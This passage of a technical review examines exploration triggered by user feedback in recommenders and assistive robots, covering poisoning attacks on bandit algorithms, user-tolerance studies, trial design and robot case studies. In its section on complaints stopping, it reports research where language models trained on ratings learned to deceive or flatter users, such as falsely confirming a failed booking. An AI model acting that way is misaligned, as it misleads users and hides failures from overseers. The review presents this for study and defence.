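where x₀ is the original opinion, u is the position of the recommended content, and α and β are constants. Without a click, the opinion drifts back towards x₀. Take someone who starts firmly against a proposal (x₀ = −1), while the platform keeps recommending articles in favour of it (u = 1). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a person who always clicks ends up at 0.25, mildly in favour. A person who gradually stops clicking returns to −1, and one who clicks less only after drifting too far can stay within a chosen distance of −1.

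The platform's click rate falls even though its articles fit the person's current opinion better than before. A trigger would treat the drop as a sign that the recommendations had stopped working. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assumed these clicking rules rather than observing them in people, so their model shows only that clicks can fall without the content getting worse.

### Feedback as instruction

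People often use feedback to tell a system what to do, even when they aren't trying to outwit it. In *Teachable Robots*, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) asked people to train a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it rewards and punishments. The robot treated these as scores for what it had just done, but many people also used them to guide its next step, for instance by rewarding an object the robot hadn't yet touched. Participants also gave more rewards than punishments, even early on, when the robot was mostly making mistakes. A level trigger with its threshold at the middle of the scale would therefore have made the robot explore too little when it most needed to.

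Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, when people trained virtual learners. In a task of this kind, a dog has to stay on a path to reach a door. People punish it for stepping off and praise it for stepping back on, and the praise can outweigh the punishment. A dog that maximised its score would then leave the path and return over and over. The teachers expected the learner to work out what they wanted, which a system that adds up their ratings does not do.

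Feedback also depends on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people judge the same behaviour more favourably from a learner that has been improving than from one that has got worse. They also point out that a trainer may praise an action less once the learner has mastered it. Feedback can therefore fall because training has succeeded, and a change trigger would then make the robot act more randomly, disrupting the behaviour it had just learned. Exploration can also lower feedback. If a random action turns out well and the system then goes back to its usual one, the user may rate the usual one lower than before.

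A system can reduce these errors by collecting ratings of past actions separately from requests for future ones. A household robot could have one button for "that was good" and another for "do this next", and only the first should affect the exploration trigger. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to guide their robot, it learned faster.

### Falsified feedback from outsiders

Groups of users can also steer a system, sometimes for good reasons. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers a service that explores little and has learned mostly from a majority with popular tastes. If everyone rates honestly, minority users keep getting popular items they don't like. The paper shows that majority users can sometimes correct this by agreeing to overrate the minority's favourites, without making anyone's recommendations worse. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research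 on TikTok users who follow and share content partly to change what other people see and so resist the suppression of marginalised identities. In ratings data alone, such campaigns look much like an attack.

An outsider who can falsify feedback can interfere with feedback-triggered exploration in two ways. They can make a particular option look good or bad, or they can make users in general look unhappy so that the system switches to its random mode. Most research covers the first method.

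*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who can alter each user's reward before the algorithm receives it. The paper proves that the attacker can make ε-greedy or UCB choose a bad option in nearly every round. With the usual decreasing exploration rate, the total falsification grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on this version of ε-greedy can succeed with fundamentally less falsification.

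Exploration makes this kind of attack harder because the attacker can't control which option a random draw selects, and must keep falsifying the other options' results to keep them looking bad. With five films and 10,000 visits, an exploration rate of 5/t gives each film only eight or nine random showings. A constant rate of 0.1 gives each film 200, and a rate of 0.4 gives each 800. An attacker who wants one film to dominate therefore has good reason to keep the system out of its random mode.

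The opposite holds for someone who wants to disrupt the system, or who has a film that hardly anyone likes. If they made users look unhappy enough to raise ε from 0.05 to 0.4, the system would show an unpopular film eight times as often, without any false ratings for that film. This follows from the formula for ε-greedy, but the papers on attacks don't cover it.

Many outsiders can add false ratings, though few can alter genuine ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to a small number of fake ratings within the normal range. The attacker can still make the algorithm choose their option almost every time, with fakes becoming a vanishing share of all ratings. The attack works because the algorithm stops trying an option once its record looks bad enough, so it never collects the genuine ratings that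 would correct the record. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) applies the same threat to systems that start from stored data. These results assume that the system treats every rating as genuine.

The number of fake ratings needed to trigger exploration depends on whether the system pools ratings across users. Suppose 80% of genuine ratings are positive and the system explores whenever the pooled share of positive ratings drops below 70%. An attacker can then trigger exploration for everyone if fake negative ratings make up more than an eighth of the total. If each user has a separate trigger, fake accounts can randomise only their own service, and an attacker has to take over a real user's account to affect that user. The per-user comparison that prevents errors from a changing mix of users therefore also protects against fake ratings.

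Collecting more ratings doesn't always expose fake ones. If outsiders supply 10% of the ratings, they can make true satisfaction rates of 80% and 70% produce the same average, such as 72.5%, by choosing how many of their fakes are positive. This lets them fake a drop or hide a real one. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (2021) proves that detection has a limit of this kind, which depends on the contaminated share of the data. Restarting after an alarm has a related weakness. The regret proof in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) relies on false alarms being rare. If an attacker can cause alarms at will, the proof gives only a crude bound, under which losses may grow in proportion to time.

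Several defences change how the algorithm uses its data. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) explains that standard methods such as UCB base most of their decisions on a few early observations, so a little corruption at the start can mislead them permanently. The paper's own algorithms tolerate a small fraction of corrupted data without needing its size as an input, but they perform worse as the corruption grows. Another method, which *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses as a comparison, discards a share of the highest and lowest ratings for each option before averaging. This can help with five-star ratings but not with likes and dislikes, because if p is the share of likes and the system discards a share c from each end, the result is (p − c)/(1 − 2c), which still rises and falls with p as the plain average does.

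Most of this work was not designed for a service with many changing users. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) observes that earlier robust methods for a common class of bandits handle a single user and don't try to identify corrupted users while running. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists a 2024 defence for bandits whose rewards change over time. That defence is closer to what a complaint trigger needs.

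Simpler measures may work better. The fake users in the model of Zeng and colleagues can rate any option, so a system that accepts ratings only for actions it showed to that account would block many of their ratings. The designer can also limit how much one account contributes and cap the total amount of exploration across the service. Before launch, the designer can add fake complaints to a copy of the system and record the share of fake complaints at which exploration begins. If that share is small, the trigger needs a second source of evidence.

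People can steer the signal harmfully without meaning to. The temporary campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* was meant to promote social good through content moderation, but it backfired because the recommender learned from it to make the platform more engaging. Companies should therefore also tell the team responsible for a trigger about planned campaigns.

### When the complaints stop

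A trigger ends its search when feedback recovers, whatever caused the recovery. Suppose 100 users are complaining. Exploration finds something better for 30, another 30 give up complaining, 20 leave, and 20 keep complaining. The complaint rate among the remaining 80 users is now 25%, down from 100%, but only 30 people are better off. The system then returns to its earlier behavior, so the 30 who gave up get the same action that made them unhappy.

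The complaint model predicts some of this silence. Suppose a user complains, gets several random actions and sees no improvement. The user learns that r is low and good finds are rare, and so has less reason to complain again.

A learning system can also find ways to win approval directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversation and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. For instance, a model could earn a good rating by telling the user that a failed booking had gone through. A system that varied its replies at random and kept whatever ended the complaints could learn to tell the same lie.

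Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so the harm was hard to see in averages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it.

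Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good.

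In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion.

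These findings concern systems trained on approval, which puts more pressure on a model than a trigger that only raises ε. They are still relevant to the trigger because it relies on the same signal as the training. A model that has learned to flatter keeps its ratings high, so it never explores, even when its advice is poor. If a random reply happens to be more honest but the user dislikes it, the system drops that reply.

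Checking for this requires a measure of success that the system can't raise just by pleasing people. For a booking assistant, that could be whether the booking exists. For advice, the designer can wait some weeks and ask a random sample of users, including those who never complained and those who have left, whether it helped. The designer should keep their answers out of the system's training and its trigger, or the system will start to learn how to influence those answers too.

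## Setting the amount of exploration in recommender systems

Recommender systems provide most of the evidence on how much exploration people will accept, because they serve many users and record what each one does next. The studies in this section tested exploration on users in general. None of them increased exploration in response to a user's unhappiness, and none documents a platform that does. They still help a designer choose a cap on exploration and decide what a system should try when a user is tired of the usual suggestions.

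### Five places, some of them random

In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. Participants could put films on a shortlist, and a panel recommended five more based on that list. Depending on the condition, zero to five of these recommendations were random picks.

Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, a summary by the same team, reports that including one or two random films made no significant difference to how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With more random films, ratings fell significantly and people interacted with the panel much less. The team chose random films to find the worst harm that exploration could do, so a service that explores only among popular films might be able to explore more.

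The study could have missed a small effect. If the six conditions were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 people, and a standard test would miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about 70% of the time. Participants also made only one choice, so the study can't show how they would feel after a month of random films.

The drop in interaction can limit what the service learns from exploration. Five random films could give it five pieces of information, but it learns little if people ignore the panel. If users' unhappiness triggers more exploration without a cap, the service could therefore learn less even though it is exploring more.

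Part of the sharp decline may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a normal recommendation appeals to the user with probability a and a random one with probability b. If k of the five films are random, the probability that at least one appeals is

1 − (1 − a)^(5−k) × (1 − b)^k

The table uses b = 0.1, with a = 0.5 for a satisfied user and a = 0.2 for a dissatisfied user, whose recommendations have stopped fitting. The last column is for a service that makes one suggestion at a time and picks it at random equally often. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study.

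| Random share | Satisfied user, five films | Dissatisfied user, five films | Satisfied user, one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 97% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 of 5 | 94% | 63% | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 90% | 59% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 | 82% | 53% | 26% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 48% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 41% | 10% |

The satisfied user loses 7 percentage points from the first two random films and 41 from the last two. The dissatisfied user loses slightly more from the first two but only 12 points from the last two. This user has less to lose overall, but no amount of exploration is nearly harmless. A finding about ordinary users may therefore not apply to the dissatisfied users who would receive more random recommendations.

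It also doesn't carry over to a voice assistant or a robot, which usually does one thing at a time. When suggestions are made one at a time, making one in five random reduces the chance of an appealing one by 16% in the last column, compared with less than 3% for a panel of five. An assistant's user has to sit through a random answer and can't skip it and pick another, as they could with a film in a panel.

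### Random novelty and chosen novelty

Google's live experiments are the best evidence that novelty can help users. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of making a recommender less repetitive on a platform with billions of users.

The first way added randomness by giving the system a bonus during training of α times the entropy of its choices, which pushed it towards choosing all items equally often. The second way quadrupled the reward when the user enjoyed a recommendation on a topic they hadn't touched in the past week.

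Before the live tests, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on recorded data:

| Method | Accuracy | Variety of topics | Enjoyed surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Added randomness, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Rewarded surprises | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

Accuracy measures how well the recommendations match what users went on to consume. Variety is the share of pairs of recommended items that are on different topics. The last column is the share of recommendations that users enjoyed and that were on a topic new to them.

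The two methods produced almost the same variety, but in the live test only the reward for surprises significantly increased users' enjoyment. Added randomness gave slightly worse results at α = 0.5 than at 0.1. The reward for surprises also significantly increased the number of days users came back. Users in this group engaged with more topics than the control group, and the difference grew over six weeks.

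A refined version also marked earlier surprises in each user's history. Significantly more casual users (those active on one to four of the past 14 days) became core users than in its control group. This is the closest the experiments come to showing that novelty helps people who are not very engaged, but a casual user may be perfectly satisfied. The paper's text describes the live gains as significant but doesn't give their size.

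The better method is also closer to exploitation than to exploration because, once trained, it recommends unfamiliar topics that it predicts the user will enjoy. The result is therefore a reason to learn which kinds of novelty a user likes, but it doesn't support raising ε.

This was a mild test of randomness. The existing system already drew some candidates at random, and a separate ranking system chose from the recommender's hundreds of candidates before users saw anything, probably removing many of the worst ones. A service without such a ranking system would expose its users to much more of the randomness.

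The effect on enjoyment also depends on the kind of novelty rewarded. When Chen and colleagues rewarded unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics, enjoyment didn't change, even though users in the recorded data had enjoyed more items from new creators.

### Benefits that an ordinary trial misses

Exploration can also help a service discover good items that nobody has tried, but an ordinary A/B test hides this benefit. Only one group of users gets exploration, but both groups share one catalogue and usually one learning system. When exploration reveals a good new film, the service recommends it to both groups.

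Suppose exploration reduces the first group's clicks by one per hundred visits, and its discoveries add three clicks per hundred visits for everybody. The first group then gains a net two clicks per hundred visits, and the second gains three. The test would show that exploration loses one click per hundred visits, although both groups get more clicks than they would without it.

To measure the full effect of exploration, the designer can split the catalogue as well as the users between two groups. Each group sees only its own half of the items, and the system learns separately from each group. Discoveries made in one group can't improve recommendations in the other, so the comparison includes their value. However, everyone has a smaller catalogue during the trial, and the trial has to run long enough for new items to reach the users who like them.

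This benefit justifies exploring, but it gives the service little reason to explore with unhappy users. If the service would learn as much about a new film from any user, it should show the film to the people who mind least. It has to experiment on a particular user only when it needs to know how that user's taste has changed.

### New users may tolerate less

Two studies suggest that people with short histories tolerate less exploration, though neither tested this on people using a live service. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* used about a million film ratings from 6,040 people and 19 million records of music listening from 1,000 people. It generated recommendations from these records with four standard algorithms, sorted the recommendations by how varied they were, and measured how often they included the item the user chose next. A user's limit was the first level of variety at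 which this hit rate stopped rising. Most users with short histories reached their limit at low levels, while the limits of users with long histories were more spread out.

The method probably exaggerates this difference. A hit rate based on few observations varies a lot by chance, and the first dip counts as the user's limit. If the rates were pure noise, half of all users would seem to reach their limit at the first step up in variety, and five sixths by the second. Shorter histories give noisier rates, so part of the pattern would appear even if everyone tolerated variety equally well. The study also didn't vary exploration experimentally, and the users never saw the recommendations.

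*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) used a language model to simulate 300 film viewers. Each simulated viewer chose the more appealing of two lists. One list contained films similar to those in the viewer's history, and up to two thirds of the other list consisted of kinds of film the viewer rarely watched.

| Films in the viewer's history | Preferred exploration, list of 5 | Preferred exploration, list of 10 |
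|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 60.8% |

The pattern fits the other study, but it is weak evidence. By the paper's measure, at most 3% of the simulated viewers got a list containing a film that the real person behind the profile had rated highly, compared with 65–80% for a standard method. The simulated viewers were therefore choosing between two poor lists. Bianchi also notes that nobody has checked the simulated choices against those of real users.

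If new users do tolerate less exploration, a designer faces a conflict, because these are the users the system has most to learn about. Asking them directly can help. Bianchi's system lets newcomers choose keywords that describe their interests, so it doesn't have to start with a series of bad guesses.

### Disappointment after a click

An unsuitable item does little harm if the user can recognize it at a glance, but it does more if it looks promising and then wastes the user's time. In the second survey by Zou and colleagues, 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time after such an experience, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform if it kept happening. The 70% figure measures stated intentions, and most respondents were members of a Chinese community for software developers. In records from a shopping platform and a video platform,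 users with more of these experiences in one week were also more likely to be less active in the next.

The retention tests treated a video as a disappointment if the user clicked on it but watched less of it than they usually watch. Two tests counted such clicks as dislikes and two counted them as weak likes. Each test ran for seven days, with 80,000 users in the experimental group and about as many in the control group.

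| Treatment of disappointing clicks | Change in next-day retention | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike, first group | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Dislike, second group | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak like, first group | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak like, second group | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Retention was lower than in the control group on seven of the 28 days. If the days are treated as independent, none of the four tests alone shows an effect clearly distinguishable from daily variation. The average gain across all 28 days was about 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.2, which is reasonable evidence of a small improvement.

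In three of the four tests, people spent less time on the platform but were more likely to return the next day. A trigger that used time spent to measure satisfaction would have counted this improvement as a decline and started exploration.

Zou and colleagues recommend that a system quickly offer other content when it detects signs that a user is disappointed. That is close to feedback-triggered exploration, but they don't suggest choosing the content at random. They also didn't test this advice, since all four experiments changed how the recommender learned from clicks and left its exploration unchanged.

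### When the user is bored

A bored user needs something different, but they may still like the item and only need a break from it, as in the satiation model described earlier.

*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) models boredom with two numbers for each user and activity. One is how many sessions must pass before the user will consider the activity again, and the other is how likely the user is to accept it after that. Suppose someone accepts drawing 80% of the time after a break of at least three sessions, and never sooner. If half of the system's suggestions come too soon, the recorded acceptance rate is 40%. Drawing then looks worse than a quiz that the same person accepts half the time. A trigger might respond to the low rate by suggesting random activities, when the system only needed to wait longer before suggesting drawing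 again.

Their method learns the waiting time first:

1. Assume that the waiting time is somewhere between 0 and 14 sessions.
2. Suggest the activity after a gap within this range, and repeat until there are five results for that gap.
3. If the user accepted less than 5% of the time, conclude that the wait must be longer. Otherwise, conclude that this gap is long enough and try shorter ones.
4. When the range is narrow enough, let an ordinary bandit algorithm learn how much the user likes the activity, and suggest it only after the required wait.

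With five results, "less than 5%" means that the user refused every time. Someone who accepts an activity 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of refusing it five times in a row, and the method would then misclassify a lack of interest as boredom.

Zvi and Kaminka tested the method on 117 simulated users. Their preferences came from real customers of ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to older people, but most of the waiting times were random. A session ended at the first refusal. With a standard bandit algorithm, users accepted an average of 2.49 activities per session. When the system also learned waiting times, the average rose to 4.58.

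Learning took an average of 562 sessions, or about nine months at two sessions a day. For one simulated user, giving the system a rough idea of each waiting time and having it test favourite activities first reduced the learning time from 519 sessions to 299. The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, with a fixed waiting time for every activity. Real boredom probably fades more gradually and depends on what else the person has been doing.

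In a separate trial with 34 real ElliQ users, the company set the same waiting times and limits for everyone, and a version of UCB chose among the permitted activities. Acceptance rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's existing rules, which included weighted random choices. The difference suggests that learning what a person likes works better than varying the suggestions partly at random. It doesn't show how much the company's boredom limits helped, because both methods used them.

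These results and Google's support targeted variety. When a user seems bored, the system should first offer something they used to like and haven't had for a while, and then a new topic chosen to suit them.

### Letting users ask for variety

A fall in satisfaction doesn't show whether a user wants more variety. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 active users of the film site MovieLens. Twelve of the 16 who answered the question had at some point found their recommendations too narrow. But of the ten who expressed a clear attitude to narrowness, six were neutral and said that narrow and broad recommendations could both be useful. A system that responded to narrowness with random films would have been wrong about what most of these ten wanted.

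Sun and colleagues then tested two additions to the site's home page with real users. One was a row of broader recommendations, and the other added a slider with five levels of variety. They report that access to broader recommendations improved engagement and general satisfaction, and that the amount of control and people's own preferences about the interface were better predictors of satisfaction. The experiment included only people who had logged in at least 12 times in a year, so it provides little evidence about newcomers or people about to leave.

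A slider also lets people who want variety ask for it directly, instead of through the misleading likes that some listeners described in the music-player experiment. Bianchi's system includes a similar control, but the simulated users only compared its results and never operated it.

Services can also label exploratory recommendations. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) had 94 people choose films with two interfaces. One mixed exploratory films into the normal recommendations, and the other put them in a separate list and told users what it was. People rated the labelled version higher for trust, transparency, novelty, diversity and satisfaction. Each person used both versions, so some may have guessed which one the researchers preferred. The result still suggests that a service can be open about exploring without putting people off.

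### Choosing a cap

None of these studies provides a cap that a designer could simply copy, because tolerance depends on how many alternatives the user can see and how much time a bad item wastes. A designer can find one as follows:

1. Choose a starting range. For a panel of five, one random item is a reasonable maximum to begin with. A service that makes one suggestion at a time should start much lower, for example at ε = 0.02.
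2. Decide in advance how large a loss in return visits would be acceptable.
3. Assign users at random to several exploration rates, including zero. Make sure that each rate gets enough people with short histories and enough with low recent satisfaction.
4. Compare return visits over several weeks, counting everyone who started, including those who left.
5. For each kind of user, take the highest rate at which the data rule out a loss larger than the acceptable one.
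6. Check how many useful responses each rate produced. If a higher rate produced no more than a lower one, use the lower one.
7. Measure the wider benefit of exploration in a separate trial with a divided catalogue. If there isn't any, lower the cap.

Step 5 may require many users. If half of users normally return, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes about 39,000 people at each exploration rate, and detecting half a point takes about 157,000. These figures are for a standard test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference. A small service won't have enough users and should choose a lower cap, because harm can go undetected in a small trial.

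### A trial of the trigger itself

A cap says how much exploration is tolerable but not whether it should increase when satisfaction falls. To test this, the service should wait until a user's feedback sets off the trigger, and then assign that user at random to one of five responses:

| Group | What the system does after the alarm |
|---|---|
| A | Keeps its usual exploration rate |
| B | Raises random exploration to the cap for a fixed number of actions |
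| C | Offers the same number of targeted alternatives, such as rested favourites or suitable new topics |
| D | Asks the user what is wrong |
| E | Makes as many extra random choices as in group B, but later, when the user's feedback is good |

Group E is necessary because B explores more than A. Without it, a benefit from more exploration in general could look like a benefit from exploring at the right time.

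Assigning people at the moment of the alarm also makes the trial much smaller. Suppose 5% of users set off the alarm, and group B's response raises the share of them who return from 50% to 52%. Comparing only those users requires about 9,800 people per group, so the service would have to monitor about 196,000 users for each group. If it instead assigned all its users in advance and compared everyone, the difference would shrink to 0.1 percentage points, and each group would need about 3.9 million people.

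The main outcome should be whether people still use the service some weeks later, together with a delayed survey. The signal that set off the alarm is a bad measure of success because it tends to recover on its own. For example, the earlier user who likes 80% of what the service shows can set off the alarm by chance, with only 13 positive responses out of 20. The next 20 responses will include 16 positive ones on average, even if the system changes nothing. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this recovery would look like an effect of exploration.

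The service should let users opt out, as the platform did in Zou and colleagues' tests. It should stop using any response that clearly drives more people away than A does. At each alarm, it should record whether feedback has fallen only for items the user has seen often, where C should do best, or for everything at once, where A or D may do better.

The trigger is justified only if B does better than A, C and E. If B beats A but not E, the timing makes no difference, and the service can explore while people are content. If B beats A but not C, users needed something different, but it didn't have to be chosen at random. If B does worse than A, that would be consistent with the proof that favours caution after a dislike.

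## Testing the schedule on assistive and social robots

The trial of the trigger described above needs about 9,800 users per group to detect a small difference in return visits. Robot studies are much smaller. Apart from one study of a museum guide robot, those in this section had between 3 and 34 participants, and each person could complete only so many trials before getting tired. A robot's mistakes can also do more harm than a bad film recommendation, because a badly chosen movement can hurt someone, possibly a person inside the machine.

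### When the user cannot leave

A system has a reason to be careful with unhappy users because they may leave. In the earlier example, showing a slightly worse film after a dislike lost the system ten likes, because a second dislike would have ended the visit. If the user can't leave, the same choice loses only 0.1 likes. The system therefore loses a hundredth as many likes when it experiments on someone who depends on it, although the experiments are just as unpleasant for that person.

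A designer can correct for this by counting the harm separately:

cost = lost reward + (added chance of leaving × value of later use) + harm to the person

The third term is still nonzero for a user who can't leave, even though the second is zero. Some people who depend on a machine can't easily complain, so feedback may not reveal the third term. Safe sets and shields have to give these users the protection that others get from being able to leave.

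Fatigue makes feedback harder to interpret. Suppose a person rates their comfort out of ten after each trial, and the ratings fall by 0.05 per trial because the person is getting tired. After 40 trials, the ratings are two points lower. A trigger would then make the robot's movements more varied, which would tire the person further. To check for this, the robot can return to a familiar setting every ten trials or so. If the rating for that setting has fallen too, the person probably needs a rest.

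In robot-assisted feeding, a designer can separate acceptable experiments from unacceptable ones by where the fork is. Over the plate, the robot can try different ways of picking up a piece of food, because if it fails, it usually just drops the piece. Near the mouth, a different angle or speed could injure someone who can't turn away. The person's attention may also drop because they are chewing, not because they are unhappy. The robot should explore only at the plate, and change how it approaches the mouth only with the person's agreement.

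### A museum guide that learned from attention

The closest thing to a field test of attention-based exploration used Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of a museum in Lincoln, England. With a fixed programme, Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days, but visitors, who were free to walk away, completed only about 18% of them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, then let the robot choose the order of the exhibits and decide when to give extra detail.

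Lindsey learns from a camera model that scores visitors' engagement from 0 to 1 about once a second. *Are you still with me?* (2020), which introduced the model, notes that engagement is an internal mental state, so a robot must infer it from outward signs. Lindsey averages the scores over each action and classifies the average as low, medium or high, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. The reward is a random number from the same third of the scale, so actions with average scores of 0.35 and 0.65 receive the same reward on average.

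A table of permitted next actions keeps the tours sensible:

| Last action | What Lindsey may do next |
|---|---|
| Wait | Keep waiting or introduce a tour |
| Introduce the tour | Go to any exhibit on the tour |
| Go to an exhibit | Describe it |
| Describe an exhibit | Give more detail, go to an exhibit it hasn't visited, or end the tour |
| Give more detail | Go to an exhibit it hasn't visited, or end the tour |
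| End the tour | Wait |

Within these limits, Lindsey uses a relative of UCB that plans over a whole tour. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action:

√(1/N) + m / (20N)

Here N is the number of times Lindsey has taken that action in the same situation, and m is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, the bonus is 1.5 after one try, 0.63 after four and 0.11 after a hundred. The situation includes the visitors' engagement level, but low engagement doesn't itself increase the bonus. Lindsey explores more with bored visitors only if it has rarely encountered them at that point in a tour and is therefore more uncertain.

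The method also tends to repeat a little-tried action over several tours before moving on to one it has never tried. Del Duchetto and Hanheide found this useful because it made the robot's behaviour more consistent. A visitor who takes a single tour would hardly notice the consistency, but it would suit a robot that serves the same person every day.

Lindsey learned for eight weeks, starting in December 2021, and then returned to the fixed programme for two weeks. During the learning period, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the probability of completing a tour rose by about 30%. Both measures fell to roughly their old levels in the final two weeks. If the 30% is a relative increase on the earlier completion rate of 18%, the new rate was about 23%, and most visitors still left early.

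These gains came while the robot was still exploring. It tried the most new things in the first week, then continued at a steady rate until it had covered about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action. So exploration doesn't have to drive people away, at least when a robot chooses among sensible actions.

However, the engagement score was lower during the learning period than before or after it. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have confused the camera model, which would explain the later recovery only if fewer visitors wore masks by then. Longer tours may also have lowered the average by keeping less interested visitors who would otherwise have left. The reward may also have favoured length over interest. Every action earns some reward, so twelve actions at low engagement earn as much on average as four at medium engagement.

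The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning. Under the fixed programme, Lindsey asked visitors whether they wanted more detail, but in the learning period it decided for them. Dropping the question alone may have kept some tours going. Comparing Lindsey with a robot that had the same choices but didn't learn would have settled this.

Lindsey's learned behavior is also the reverse of feedback-triggered exploration in one respect. It often gave extra detail early in a tour, but later in the tour it did so only when engagement was medium or high.

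### Discomfort and wandering attention

Robots can also learn from signs of discomfort. In an early pilot study with twelve people, a robot read small body signals and adjusted its distance, its gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. It used a policy gradient method, which tries slight variations on the current settings and moves them in whatever direction seems to help. The robot adapted to individual preferences, and the variations it tried stayed close to what each person already accepted. A robot that widened its search when users were unhappy would make its largest changes when they were most uncomfortable.

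Attention is a less direct sign of how someone feels, because people look away from a robot when they are busy. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people to prepare a tray for a patient in a simulated hospital. Each person did the task twice, once with each of two versions of a robot assistant. One version followed them, offered help whenever they turned or moved, and asked them to look at it if they spoke without facing it. The other mostly kept its distance and spoke up only when they turned towards it or reached a place where they might need help.

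| | Insistent robot | Selective robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 1.91 |
| Engagement | 3.64 | 3.57 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Number who preferred it | 14 | 15 |

Responding to every shift of attention made the robot more intrusive without making people meaningfully more engaged. Some of the people who preferred the insistent robot agreed that it was intrusive but liked its company. The two versions differed in both how closely they followed people and how often they spoke, so the study can't show which difference caused the annoyance. Both versions also followed fixed rules rather than exploring. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any design that tries something new whenever a user looks away.

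### An exoskeleton that avoids gaits its wearer dislikes

An exoskeleton moves its wearer's legs, so every experiment acts on the wearer's body. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) tested a method for learning which ways of walking a person finds comfortable. They varied the length and duration of each step and the roll and pitch of the pelvis, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits and rated them very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it.

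After each rating, the algorithm updates an estimate m of how much the wearer would like each gait, with an uncertainty s. It then draws 500 gaits at random and keeps those for which

m + λs > b

where b is the boundary between very bad and bad. Of these, it picks the gait whose rating should tell it most about the wearer's preferences. This is deliberate exploration with a filter.

λ sets how cautious the filter is. The experiments used 0.45, which makes the filter optimistic. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the filter admits any gait whose probability of being very bad is below 67%. A λ of −0.45 would lower that limit to 33%, and a λ of about −1.64 would lower it to 5%. Li and colleagues chose a tolerant rule because they considered an occasional bad gait acceptable, unlike the catastrophic errors that safe exploration usually tries to prevent.

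The researchers' own simulations suggest that the algorithm could have been more cautious with little loss of accuracy. With λ at −0.45, it tried fewer very bad gaits than with no filter, predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well, and predicted ratings slightly better.

After 30 gaits, less than 2% of those available, the algorithm predicted most of the wearer's ratings for the remaining ten to within one category. All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll or pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. A general fallback gait might therefore suit some wearers badly.

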